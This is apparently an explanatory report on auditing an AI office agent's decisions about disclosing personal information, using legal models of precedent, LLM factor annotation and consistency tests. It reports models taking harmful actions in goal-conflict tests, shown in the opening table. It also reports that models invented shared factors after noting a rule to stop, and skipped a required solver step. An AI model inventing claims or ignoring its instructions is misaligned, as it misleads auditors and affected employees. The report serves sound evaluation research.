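| How the model met the conflict | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| Choice between two labels | 37.5% |
| One sentence describing its next action | 47.8% |
| Tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the harmful action named as the only way to keep the goal | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with that left for the model to infer | 25.4% |
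| Mailbox, with the relevant messages also left for it to find | 2.8% |

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused. It mostly failed to reach the decision, and an agent better at searching a mailbox might reach it more often.

Dong and colleagues gave four newer models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as agentic tasks, and the models' priorities differed between the two. Keeping the same model but changing the harness, the software that supplies the tools and runs the agent's steps, often moved scores by as much as switching to another developer's model. One such change raised conformity from seventh to second among Claude Sonnet 4.6's values. The same harness could also push two models in opposite directions, so an auditor cannot apply the same correction to every model.

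How highly agents appear to rank privacy can depend heavily on the method. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) tested models on 3,000 written dilemmas and found that they generally give privacy high priority. In one of the value systems Dong and colleagues used, privacy ranked in the bottom three of 14 everyday values for all 14 agents. The two studies used different models and set privacy against different values, so neither refutes the other. But a company choosing an office agent would draw opposite conclusions about confidentiality from the two rankings.

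The kind of document a model is writing can change its choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected 1.2 million choices from five models that were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no such task. The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The rates at which they traded one outcome against another were less stable, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The researchers did not separate changes in what a model prefers from changes in its guess about what the user expects. This distinction matters less for an audit of conduct, because an agent that discloses an employee's address exposes the employee equally in both cases.

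### One ranking or many cases

Researchers who summarise a model's values in one ranking can point to good results. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

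where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single scale like this works only if a model seldom prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of this kind to seven models and predicted 94.4% of the choices they had left out. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more coherent, even though they had to carry out the task they chose. A ranking can also give warning of trouble. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, a model's priorities among 16 values helped to predict risky behaviour, including on a separate safety test.

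These fits work best within the format that produced them. Zhou and Ackerman promised models particular outcomes as rewards for good work. Judges preferred the work done for a reward the model ranked high over the work done for one it ranked low in only 51.2% of comparisons, about chance. When the prompt simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result in 76.8% of comparisons with the same prompt without the urging. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise models' numerical estimates of what a person would pay for things. Their result concerns models' judgements about other people, so it bears only indirectly on the models' own priorities. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's value preference as a probability distribution that depends on context.

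A ranking of values would be a poor guide to single decisions even if it never changed. "Safety above confidentiality" does not say whether a slight risk justifies revealing a serious secret. Weights do better, because they can reflect how much is at stake. An auditor could give each of the six factors a weight and predict disclosure whenever the d-weights outweigh the w-weights by some fixed margin. That is a serious rival to a case base, but some sensible patterns of decision do not fit it:

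| Factors present | Decision |
|---|---|
| d1 (safety), w1 (confidence) | Disclose |
| d1 (safety), w3 (health) | Withhold |
| d2 (consent), w3 (health) | Disclose |
| d2 (consent), w1 (confidence) | Withhold |

Danger might justify breaking a confidence about where someone is staying, but not releasing a medical history that would not help. A person's consent permits disclosing their own health information, but not what a colleague said about them in confidence. No set of weights reproduces all four decisions. Together, the two disclosures require the combined weight of danger and consent (d1 + d2) to exceed that of confidentiality and medical privacy (w1 + w3) by more than twice the margin, and the two refusals rule this out. A case base can hold all four decisions because no two of them resolve the same conflict between values in opposite ways.

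It is uncertain whether real agents decide like this. The rarity of cycles in large models and the nearly additive choices of Qwen2.5 are evidence for weights, but the shifts between contexts and formats are evidence against any single set of weights. The auditor can record cases without settling this question and fit weights to them later, but could not recover the cases from the weights alone. An employee whose medical record the agent has released would also learn more from cases than from being told that privacy ranks fourth.

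Each entry in the case base should record the factors, the wording, the count of each outcome, and the agent's instructions, harness and model version. If the same factors lead to different decisions in two deployments, the auditor can keep a separate case base for each or look for another factor that distinguishes the deployments.

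## Using a language model to find factors and compare cases

An agent's log consists of messages and documents, but models of precedent take lists of factors as input. Someone has to read each request and decide which factors it contains, which researchers call factor ascription. At five minutes each, 5,000 requests would take one person more than ten weeks. A language model can do this in hours, so auditors will want to use one to find factors, and perhaps also to compare the resulting cases. The evidence is stronger for using it to find factors than for using it to compare cases.

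### Marking the factors in a text

The usual method is to give a model the definition of every factor, some correctly marked examples and a text, and ask it which factors the text contains. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes an early trial on American court opinions about drivers whom police suspected of carrying drugs. GPT-3.5 received the annotation instructions and dozens of examples, then suggested which factor, if any, each sentence contained. People made the final choice, and the suggestions saved them time. GPT-4 performed about as well as trained students on another task, labelling sentences that explain legal concepts.

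For the office agent, the prompt might define w2 as "the agent could not confirm that the named sender wrote the message" and give the claims officer's message as an example. The model should quote the words that support each factor, so a person can check the label without rereading the whole thread.

Small error rates add up across factors. If a model is right about each factor 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all six office factors right in 0.98^6 = 89% of cases, and all 26 of CATO's factors right in 59%. A single missed factor can also change an argument. If the model overlooks w2 in the request from the supposed first-aid officer, the only remaining difference from c1 is w3, which the disclosure side can downplay. The precedent would then seem to support sending a list of medicines to someone whose identity nobody has confirmed.

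### Having a model propose the list

A model can also help draw up the list of factors. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 174 opinions about police stops. GPT-4 first located the paragraphs containing the court's analysis and conclusion. Models then read 50 of the opinions in batches of ten and proposed factors. The prompt explained what a factor is, with an example from trade secrets law, but listed no factors for police stops. The proposals were rough and overlapped, so a person new to this area of law merged and sharpened them. Models did the same separately, following the same guidelines.

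To test the lists, the researchers had Llama 3 and GPT-4o mark the factors in the opinions, then trained simple statistical models to predict from those marks whether the court had found the police suspicion reasonable. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guesswork. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because always answering "reasonable" is right 71% of the time. One of the two statistical models gave these scores:

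| List of factors | Marked by an expert | Marked by Llama 3 | Marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Proposed by a model, refined by a person | not tested | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Proposed and refined by models | not tested | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The experts' list had a clearer advantage with the other statistical model, scoring 0.66 with the expert's marks and 0.61 with Llama's, against 0.46 for the list the person had refined. Only about 35 opinions, a fifth of the total, were available for testing, so a difference of 0.1 may well be due to chance. The choice of annotator seems to have mattered as much as the choice of list, since GPT-4o did much worse than Llama 3 with the experts' definitions.

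A list of factors can predict fairly well and still include some that are not reasons. Every refined list, including the person's, included the officer's training and experience. Courts often mention this, but it bears on whether to believe the officer, not on whether the driver gave grounds for suspicion. An agent's log could mislead a model in the same way if a phrase such as "company policy" appears in most refusals without explaining any of them. But Llama also proposed a plausible factor that the experts lacked, the use of disguise. It came from an opinion's mention of boxes wrapped in Christmas paper, which the researchers had not noticed.

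The models in this experiment could read the court's explanation, and their instructions required each factor to support the court's conclusion. An agent's nearest equivalent to a judicial opinion is its reasoning trace, but an auditor who takes factors from the trace assumes that it contains the agent's real reasons, which is part of what the audit has to test. It is safer to have the model propose factors from the requests and documents alone. This will probably produce more irrelevant factors, but the auditor can use paired scenarios to find the ones that never change a decision.

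### Disputes over whether a factor is present

People can still disagree about factors after reading the text carefully. In *Argument Schemes for Factor Ascription*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson set out four ways to argue that a factor applies. The simplest relies on the ordinary meaning of words. If an employee wrote "please keep this to yourself", she gave the information in confidence, unless another fact makes an exception, such as her telling the whole team the next day.

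Where a factor depends on degree, one argues by comparing the new case with an earlier one on the same dimension. If a message from a familiar address once counted as unverified, a message from an unknown address should too. Sometimes two dimensions must be balanced, such as urgency and privacy in police searches. The factor then applies on one side of a line fitted to past decisions. The remaining kind of argument is by analogy. An American court once held that a mother who saw her child injured had the "close relationship" needed for compensation. A kindergarten teacher also loves the child, but Bench-Capon and Atkinson find the analogy with the mother too weak.

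Some precedents settle only whether a factor is present. In one trade secrets case, the plaintiff argued that the defendant's product was identical to its own. The court disagreed, and since every factor it accepted favoured the defendant, it had no competing factors to weigh. Bench-Capon and Atkinson call such rulings ascription precedents. An auditor can keep a file of them, with entries such as "known officer, unconfirmed message: w2 present", and give it to every annotator.

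Annotators may also disagree because they hold different values. Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon, in *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments*, use a 1944 case in which a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a woman's hand. Two judges, Gibson and Traynor, agreed that she should win but disagreed about when a manufacturer is responsible for a defect. In the model, a judge ascribes the factor "responsible" if

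Σ (w_v · x_v) over the values it promotes ≥ |Σ (w_v · x_v) over the values it demotes|,

where w_v is the weight the judge gives to value v, and x_v is how far ascribing the factor promotes or demotes that value. If a court can only presume negligence, holding the manufacturer responsible promotes the public good by 2 and demotes fairness by 1. Gibson's weights for these values are 3 and 5, and since 6 ≥ 5 he ascribes the factor. If the manufacturer was not negligent, the degrees are 4 and 3, and Gibson does not ascribe it, because 12 < 15. Traynor's weights are 8 and 4, so he does (32 ≥ 12). The authors chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and did not measure them.

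The same thing can happen when a model annotates the cases, which is a reason to use a different model from the one that runs the agent. If the agent's model treats familiar names as verified, it will leave out w2 in the same cases where the agent overlooked it, and the case base will look more consistent than it is.

### Checking the annotations

At least two annotators should apply the same definitions without seeing each other's labels. Raw agreement can look impressive when a factor is rare, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa,

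κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In *LAMUS* (2026), two experts sorted 600 sentences from US Supreme Court opinions into six types, such as fact, issue and conclusion. They agreed on 87.3%, which gives a kappa of 0.85, and their average agreement with a model's labels was 89.2%. The sample contained equal numbers of each type, which keeps chance agreement low. Suppose instead that two annotators each find w3 in 5% of requests and agree on 93% of all requests. Chance alone would produce agreement of 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.26.

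Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because models can share a mistake. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models from different providers classified passages of privacy policies. All three agreed 78.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.858, but the paper warns that this agreement reflects a clear prompt and a manageable task, not the converging judgement of experts. The choice of annotator can also change an audit's main result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases to judge whether a model's reasoning text acknowledged what had influenced its answer. The share judged to do so ranged from 69.7% to 82.6%, depending on the method.

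A person should therefore check a random sample with the model's labels hidden. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) did this for all 26 CATO factors while preparing texts for a study of models' internal activity. One model wrote passages of two to four sentences, a second marked them against the 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The human labels matched the models' on 217 of 220 passages (98.6%).

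That figure is high, but the test was easy. Each passage was meant to express one factor, and the researchers discarded passages in which the models did not confirm it. Even a classifier that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words could identify the factors almost perfectly. A long mail thread with several competing considerations would be harder. The sample also contained only eight passages per factor. If a model is wrong about some factor 10% of the time, a check of eight passages has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of finding no error. With 30 passages, that chance falls to 4%, so an auditor should check at least that many for any factor that decides many cases.

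Annotators should not see the outcome either, because someone who knows that the agent refused the claims officer will look for a reason to refuse and easily find w2. The auditor should remove the agent's reply and reasoning before the annotator reads the request. Other cases in the same prompt may also affect the labels. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), six Claude and GPT models decided requests under written rules after seeing similar past cases. When the prompt omitted the outcomes of those cases, all six models approved less often if the facts of the past cases called for approval than if they called for denial. The experiment tested decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about annotation, but giving each request a fresh prompt takes little effort.

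### Testing models on case comparison

When cases are lists of factors, they can be compared by following rules. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this with CATO's hierarchy. The prompt contained the relevant definitions, a worked example and two cases with four factors each. For the two harder tasks, it also included the hierarchy as a text diagram. The correct answers came from a symbolic solver, a program that applies the rules exactly.

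The experiment had three tasks, with 253 instances of each. In the first, the model had to list every distinction, in the sense defined earlier, between a current case and a precedent. In the second, it received one distinction and had to say whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether a lawyer could downplay it. In the third, it had to list every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise but cannot downplay. An answer to the first or third task counted as correct only if the whole set matched the solver's, and an answer to the second only if both judgements were right.

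The second and third tasks rely on a hierarchy in which each link is strong or weak, and a path from a factor to a concern is strong only if all its links are. A weak path gives no support if the same case contains a factor for the other side with a strong path to the same concern. According to the prompt, a lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it supports some concern for which the other case has no effective support. The lawyer's opponent can downplay it if the other case has alternative support for a concern that the distinction supports. A factor may lie below several concerns, so a distinction can meet both conditions, in which case it is not significant.

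| Model | List distinctions | Judge one distinction | Find all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3 (reasoning) | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3 (non-reasoning) | 100% | 30.04% | 0.00% |

Part of the fall in the last column comes from the scoring. The instance that Zhang and colleagues examine in detail has four distinctions. A model that judges each one correctly 78.66% of the time would get all four right in 0.7866^4 = 38% of instances if its errors were independent, which is close to what the reasoning version of Qwen3 achieved. The same calculation gives 72% for GPT-5, but it scored only 23%, so it had some further difficulty carrying out the whole analysis. In one example, gpt-oss-120b missed a path through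 the hierarchy and so called a distinction significant even though the other case had alternative support.

Some of the errors may also be artefacts, because the rule for downplaying is worded differently in the main text, the worked example and the prompt. If the solver applied a different version of the rule from the one in the prompt, it would have marked some reasonable answers wrong.

Models often wrote more reasoning text when their answers were wrong. In the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. The paper describes this pattern as consistent, but in its own figures Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less when it was wrong, and the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was small. Hard instances probably cause both long reasoning and mistakes, so length is at best a weak warning sign of error.

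All six models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor basis for conclusions about current models. A newer paper, *LegalScope* (2026), tested related skills on real Chinese cases. In all seven areas of law, models scored lower on average for choosing relevant authorities than for constructing arguments (66.0 versus 73.1 in contract cases, for example). The paper cautions that the two scores assess different things, so the gap does not show that one skill is harder.

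### Attacks between arguments and invented factors

Comparing cases produces arguments that attack one another, so the comparison requires working out which arguments survive. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) turned this task into puzzles about witnesses in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*. The reader should believe each witness unless there is testimony that the witness is lying. In one puzzle, Alice says that the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's testimony defeats Charlie's, but nobody disputes Bob's, so the reader should not believe Alice. GPT-4o got this wrong when the witnesses appeared in that order and right when the order was reversed.

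On simple chains of up to 25 witnesses, where guessing gives about 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-4o 72.3%. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, solved all 75 chains in its test. It also solved 91.6% of 262 branching puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had failed, and in every error it accepted a claim it should have rejected. These models are older still, and reasoning models had clearly begun to improve on the earlier results.

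A program can solve such puzzles exactly. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives the standard procedure for an argumentation framework, a set of arguments with a record of which attacks which. It starts with no accepted arguments, E_0 = ∅, and repeats

E_(k+1) = all arguments whose every attacker is itself attacked by something in E_k

until nothing changes. Nobody attacks Bob or Dan, so the first round accepts both. The second round adds nothing, because no accepted argument attacks Bob, and Alice stays out. The order of the witnesses makes no difference.

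Models can also make mistakes when they write out an argument from correct lists. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, gave eight models 90 sets of three trade secrets cases, each with its factors, and asked for the three-step arguments of HYPO and CATO. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the factors that each argument mentioned. The researchers scored invention as

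1 − (factors wrongly attributed to a case) / (factors actually in the three cases).

On the 60 sets that allowed an argument, every model scored above 90%, and GPT-4o reached 99.6% on the standard version. Its rare errors included attributing a factor to a precedent that lacked it. Omissions were more common. On the standard version, the arguments mentioned between 42% and 85% of the available factors. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a good argument need not mention every factor. But some models left out shared factors that would have helped the side they were arguing for.

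In the other 30 sets, the current case had no factor in common with either precedent, and the instructions required the models to stop. GPT-4o stopped in 87% of them, and three of the eight models never did. One model's reasoning text mentioned the rule about stopping, but the model then generated a false claim that the cases shared two factors. An audit could easily produce this kind of false argument, since many requests will have no close precedent. A program can prevent this by checking for shared factors before prompting the model.

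### What to give a model and what to give a solver

An auditor should use a short program, rather than a language model, to list the distinctions, find the significant ones and work out which arguments survive. The program gives the same answer every time and takes little computation, and anyone who doubts a result can trace it. Fifty cases form 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, so at GPT-5's rate of 92%, one judgement per pair would leave about 200 mistakes. A newer model might make none, but the program would still have these advantages, so the auditor doesn't need to settle how well the newest models compare cases.

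A solver cannot correct a wrong description of a case, and it can use only the assumptions it is given in writing. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared three ways of deciding whether a contract supports a statement: a model alone, a model reasoning in formal notation, and a model that translates the text for a solver. The five models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, misread formal notation, added unstated assumptions and sometimes gave plausible answers without running the solver on the logic. A substantial share of legally sound inferences failed the solver's test because they depended on assumptions that the text did not state. The office example involves such an assumption, about whether an official role can offset doubt about a sender's identity. This assumption belongs in the written hierarchy, where people can dispute it. The audit software should also call the solver itself and store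 the output, so that a model cannot skip this step.

A language model is most useful where the input is ordinary language. It can propose factors, mark them with supporting quotations and suggest which earlier rulings on a factor resemble a new dispute. People should approve the list of factors, decide the disputed ones and check the hidden-label sample. The model can also explain the solver's result in a few plain sentences to an employee who asks why the agent released her address. If the explanation includes factor codes, a program can check that it mentions every significant distinction and no factor that the case lacks.

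## Testing whether decisions are consistent with earlier ones

Once the agent's decisions are recorded as lists of factors, a short program can check whether they contradict one another, provided it has an exact definition of a contradiction. The two best-known definitions come from a 2011 article by the philosopher John Horty. His book (Horty, 2025) develops the theory into a general account of how courts build up a shared ranking of reasons.

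### The result model and the reason model

The result model uses only facts and outcomes. A new case must have the same outcome as a precedent if it is at least as strong for that outcome, meaning it has every factor that favoured the outcome in the precedent and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. If the agent once disclosed an address despite one objection, it must disclose again when the same factors support disclosure and there is no further objection.

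The reason model also uses the reason for the earlier decision, which may be only some of the winning side's factors. Write a case as c = (X, R, s), where X is the set of factors present, s is the outcome, and R is the reason, a set of factors in X that favour s. Let B be any set of factors for s, and A any set of factors against it. Then c ranks B above A exactly when

R ⊆ B and A ⊆ X,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Every set of reasons that contains R outranks every set of opposing factors that were present in the case. The threatened employee's case, c1, therefore ranks d1 (safety) above w1 (confidence), and also ranks d1 and d2 together above w1. It does not rank d1 against w2, because the requester in c1 was verified. Nor does it say how d3, the official role, compares with anything on its own.

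A case base is inconsistent if it ranks A above B and also B above A. A consistent case base forces a decision if making the opposite decision would make it inconsistent, whichever available reason supported that opposite decision.

The reason model restricts the reasons for a decision as well as its outcome. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, imagines that a court let an airline refuse a passenger's leashed or caged crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk. A later passenger's dog poses the same kind of risk and is also restrained, but it is an assistance animal. The court may find for this passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, but not because it is restrained, since the crocodile was too. Similarly, if a request has all the factors of c1 and also concerns health, the agent can withhold the information because of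 w3 but not because of w1.

The two models agree whenever the reason includes all the winning factors. When it leaves some out, the reason model is stricter. For example, when the verified neighbour with no official role asks for the threatened employee's address, the request has the factors {d1, w1}. c1 forces disclosure under the reason model, but the agent may refuse under the result model because d3 is missing.

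### The test and its cost

Applying the reason model's definition directly means comparing every possible reason on one side with every possible reason on the other. With m factors for one side and n for the other, there are 2^(m+n) such pairs, so each added factor doubles the number. Horty proved a shortcut, which Canavotto describes in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. Two cases with opposite outcomes contradict each other exactly when each contains the other's reason.

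To test a new decision with factors F and reason R against a consistent case base:

1. Take each earlier case with the opposite outcome. Call its factors X and its reason Q.
2. If R ⊆ X and Q ⊆ F, report a contradiction between the two cases.
3. If no earlier case produces a contradiction, add the new decision to the case base.

To test a whole log, the program applies step 2 to every pair of cases with opposite outcomes. With p disclosures and q refusals, it makes p × q comparisons, so 50 cases need at most 25 × 25 = 625. For the result model, the program counts all the winning factors as the reason.

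The agent's first two cases are consistent. The reason in c1 is d1, which is absent from c2, so the two decisions cannot contradict each other.

### How much two cases settle

Of the 64 possible combinations of the six office factors, 7 × 7 = 49 have at least one factor on each side. The other 15 involve no tradeoff. A few of the 49 show how the models differ:

| Factors in the new request | Reason model | Result model |
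|---|---|---|
| d1, w1 | Disclose | Free |
| d1, d2, d3, w1 | Disclose | Disclose |
| d3, w2 | Withhold | Free |
| d1, w1, w2 | Free | Free |

Under the reason model, c1 forces disclosure whenever d1 is present and w1 is the only objection. This covers four situations, since d2 and d3 may each be present or absent. Likewise, c2 forces withholding whenever w2 is present and d3 is the only factor for disclosure, which covers another four. The case base therefore forces a decision in 8 of the 49 situations, and this share, its coverage, is 16%. Under the result model, c1 also requires d3 and c2 also requires w3, so each forces a decision in only two situations and coverage is 4 out of 49, or 8%. These figures include the situations in c1 and c2 themselves.

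More generally, suppose a precedent's reason has r of the n factors on its side, and the precedent overcame k opposing factors. Under the reason model it forces

2^(n − r) × (2^k − 1)

of the situations with factors on both sides. For c1 this gives 2² × 1 = 4. If the agent disclosed because of d1 despite all three objections, that single decision would force 4 × 7 = 28 situations. An auditor who can run only a few dilemmas will therefore learn most from those in which one factor faces strong opposition.

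If most real requests come from unverified officials, c2 could settle most of them while covering only four of the 49 situations. When a log is available, the auditor should report coverage of the logged requests as well as coverage of the situations.

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) proves that a case base is consistent exactly when it fits some decision procedure in which adding a factor for an outcome, or removing a factor against it, never reverses that outcome. Only 7,828,354 of the 2^64 ways of deciding the office agent's 64 situations have this property. A contradiction in the log is evidence that the agent lacks it, or that the coding or the recorded reasons are wrong.

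In the reason model, Liu and colleagues fit the procedure to a trimmed version of each case, which keeps the reason and the opposing factors but drops the other winning factors. Recording d1 as the reason for c1 therefore commits the auditor to a claim about {d1, w1}, a request the agent may never have received. Someone studying old judgments would have to trust the judge's stated reason, but the auditor can test the claim by sending the agent that request. If the agent discloses in {d1, w1} and withholds in {d3, w2}, the result model applied to those two new cases forces decisions in the same eight situations, without any assumption about reasons. At 20 runs per situation, this takes 40 runs, which seems worthwhile.

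### Reasons that do not add up

Suppose the agent now receives {d1, w1, w2}, which neither c1 nor c2 settles. Someone reports a threat and asks for an address given in confidence, but the agent cannot verify who is writing. The agent withholds the address because of w2, and this decision becomes case c3. It contradicts neither earlier case, and it ranks w2 above d1. The agent must now withhold in four more situations, those in which w2 is present and d1 is the only factor for disclosure. Coverage under the reason model rises to 12 out of 49, or 24%.

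The case base still leaves {d1, d3, w2} open. It ranks w2 above d1 (from c3) and above d3 (from c2), but in no case did w2 overcome both together. Danger and an official role might together justify disclosure even though neither does alone. The reason model does not add their strengths, as a model with numerical weights would. As a result, a case base can record patterns that no set of weights fits, but its coverage stays low, so the auditor has to run the combinations that matter most.

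### The view that precedents lay down rules

Some legal theorists, including Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, think that a precedent binds later courts through a rule. Following their work, Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, defines a rule-based model as one that extracts strict rules from individual cases, where a strict rule settles the outcome whenever it applies. Mullins explains that, on the rule view, a court that distinguishes a precedent is modifying the precedent's rule, and perhaps covertly overruling the precedent.

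Strict rules would settle far more of the office agent's requests than priorities do, but they would sometimes conflict. Suppose c1 stands for "if someone's safety is at risk, disclose" and c2 for "if the requester is unverified, withhold". Each rule applies in 4 × 7 = 28 of the 49 situations. Both apply in 16 of them and give opposite answers. Only one rule applies in another 24, which gives a clear answer, and neither applies in the remaining 9. The agent would have to break one of its rules in c3, where both apply. Rigoni makes a similar point about contracts. If a court enforces an oral agreement to deliver fifty widgets, a strict reading of its rule would require later courts to enforce every oral agreement.

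The reason model also gives each case a rule, but only a default one, which later courts can set aside when they face a new opposing reason. Because the model includes these rules, Rigoni uses it to represent the rule-based side in a comparison with theories of analogy, and warns that the label "rule-based" causes confusion. Horty replies to the rule view in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* by setting out two apparently different models of precedent and proving them equivalent. He then argues that courts are best understood as ranking reasons bit by bit, in response to particular circumstances, rather than as making and modifying rules. Since the models are equivalent, we cannot tell from decisions alone which description is right, so Horty's case for reasons has to rest on which one explains the practice better.

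An audit should test the rule view seriously, because an agent's instructions may well contain strict rules, such as "never release personal information to an unverified sender". The auditor can check for such a rule by sending the request that would test it most severely, {d1, d2, d3, w2}. If the agent still withholds because of w2, the reason model also requires withholding in all 28 situations that include w2. The two accounts would then differ only when a request includes a factor for disclosure that isn't on the list. A strict rule would still require withholding, but the reason model no longer would.

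### Matters of degree

Yes-or-no factors cannot represent a precedent in which the court said how much of something was enough. Prakken compares several ways of representing such precedents, using an example about tax. Someone spends 30 months abroad and earns 60% of their income there. A court decides that their tax residence has changed and adds that 12 months would have been enough. A second person spends 24 months abroad. Under the result model, a court can decide that this person's tax residence has not changed because 24 months is less than 30, even though the first court said 12 months would have been enough.

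One remedy is to record a sufficient value for every dimension, here 12 months and 60%. The precedent then forces a change of residence if the second person earned 75% of their income abroad, but not if they earned 50%. Prakken also allows a reason that mentions only the 12 months. Income then no longer matters, so the precedent forces a change even at 50%, which a court may think goes too far. In a model based on Rigoni's earlier work, each dimension has a point or range where its values switch from favouring one side to favouring the other. If anything below 60% favours the old residence, then 50% is a new reason against a change, and the court is again free to decide either way.

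Prakken criticises Rigoni's approach because people often cannot say which side a value favours without knowing the case. Horty's dimension-based models reduce this difficulty by replacing a general switching point with a reference value for each case, but somebody still has to find that value in the decision. Prakken adds that Horty's 2019 version is no stricter than the result model, a problem that a 2020 revision avoids.

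An auditor can measure the point at which an agent's decision changes, whereas a reader of court opinions has to guess where a court's would. To treat doubt about the sender as a dimension, the auditor could rank four messages from least to most doubtful: one confirmed by telephone, one from a familiar address, one from a new address, and one from an address that imitates a colleague's. Running the same request at each level shows where the agent stops disclosing. That level may shift when someone is in danger, so the auditor should run the series with and without d1. Until these tests are done, the result model is the safest choice because it needs only the order of the levels.

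### Factor hierarchies

Both of Horty's original models go straight from factors to an outcome, although judges often reach intermediate conclusions. *Rule based Classifier Models* builds on work by Canavotto and others that places the reason model within a hierarchy of factors. The hierarchy can change which decisions a case base forces. In the office hierarchy, d3 and w2 both bear on whether the requester has standing. Suppose the auditor reads c2 as a ruling that an unverified official has no standing, and c3 as a ruling that lack of standing outweighs danger. Then the case base forces withholding in {d1, d3, w2}, which the flat list of factors leaves open. The official role has already failed to give standing, so it cannot count again when lack of standing is weighed against danger.

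That conclusion depends on the assumption that an official role matters only because it gives standing. If an official could also do more than a stranger to stop the threat, the role would strengthen the case for disclosure, and the flat model would correctly leave the question open. The log doesn't contain enough evidence to settle this, but running the agent on {d1, d3, w2} might. If the agent discloses, the assumption or one of the two readings is wrong.

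### Case bases that are already inconsistent

Real logs will contain contradictions. Suppose that in case c4 the agent refuses the neighbour's request, {d1, w1}, because the employee gave the address in confidence. This contradicts c1 under the reason model, because d1 is present in c4 and w1 is present in c1. The two cases are consistent under the result model, since c1 had the extra support of d3.

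Taken literally, the reason model can no longer be applied at this point, because it requires each new decision to leave the case base consistent and no decision can now do that. Canavotto develops a remedy, suggested by Horty, that requires only that a new decision add no new inconsistency. To apply it, the auditor looks for two kinds of earlier case. A defeater is a case with the opposite outcome that contradicts the proposed decision by the test above. A supporter is a case with the same outcome whose reason is contained in the proposed reason and already outweighed every opposing factor in the new request. The revised model rules out a decision only if it has at least one defeater and no supporter.

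Suppose the neighbour asks again and the employee has now consented, so the factors are {d1, d2, w1}. Withholding because of w1 has c1 as a defeater and has no supporter, because there was no consent in c4. Disclosing because of d1 has c4 as a defeater but c1 as a supporter. Disclosure is therefore forced, even though the case base contradicts itself about danger and confidence. In the neighbour's original request, each decision has one defeater and one supporter, so the agent may decide either way.

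Canavotto proves that this model never forces both outcomes and always permits at least one. The model also takes little computation to run, needing at most p + 2q comparisons when p earlier cases had the opposite outcome and q had the proposed one. For 50 cases split evenly, the maximum is 75.

The contradiction does not change the coverage figure. With c1 to c4 in the case base, {d1, w1} no longer forces a decision, but {d1, w1, w3} now forces withholding, so coverage stays at 12 of 49. An auditor should report the number of contradictory pairs alongside coverage.

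When both outcomes are permitted but each would contradict a precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. In a log, a hundred copies of one routine request would count as a hundred supporters, so counting each distinct situation once would be better.

Courts have other ways of choosing between conflicting precedents. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the rank of courts and the order of decisions to a formal model. The model sets aside precedents overruled by a court with the power to do so, and those decided in ignorance of a binding precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) formalises the principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails.

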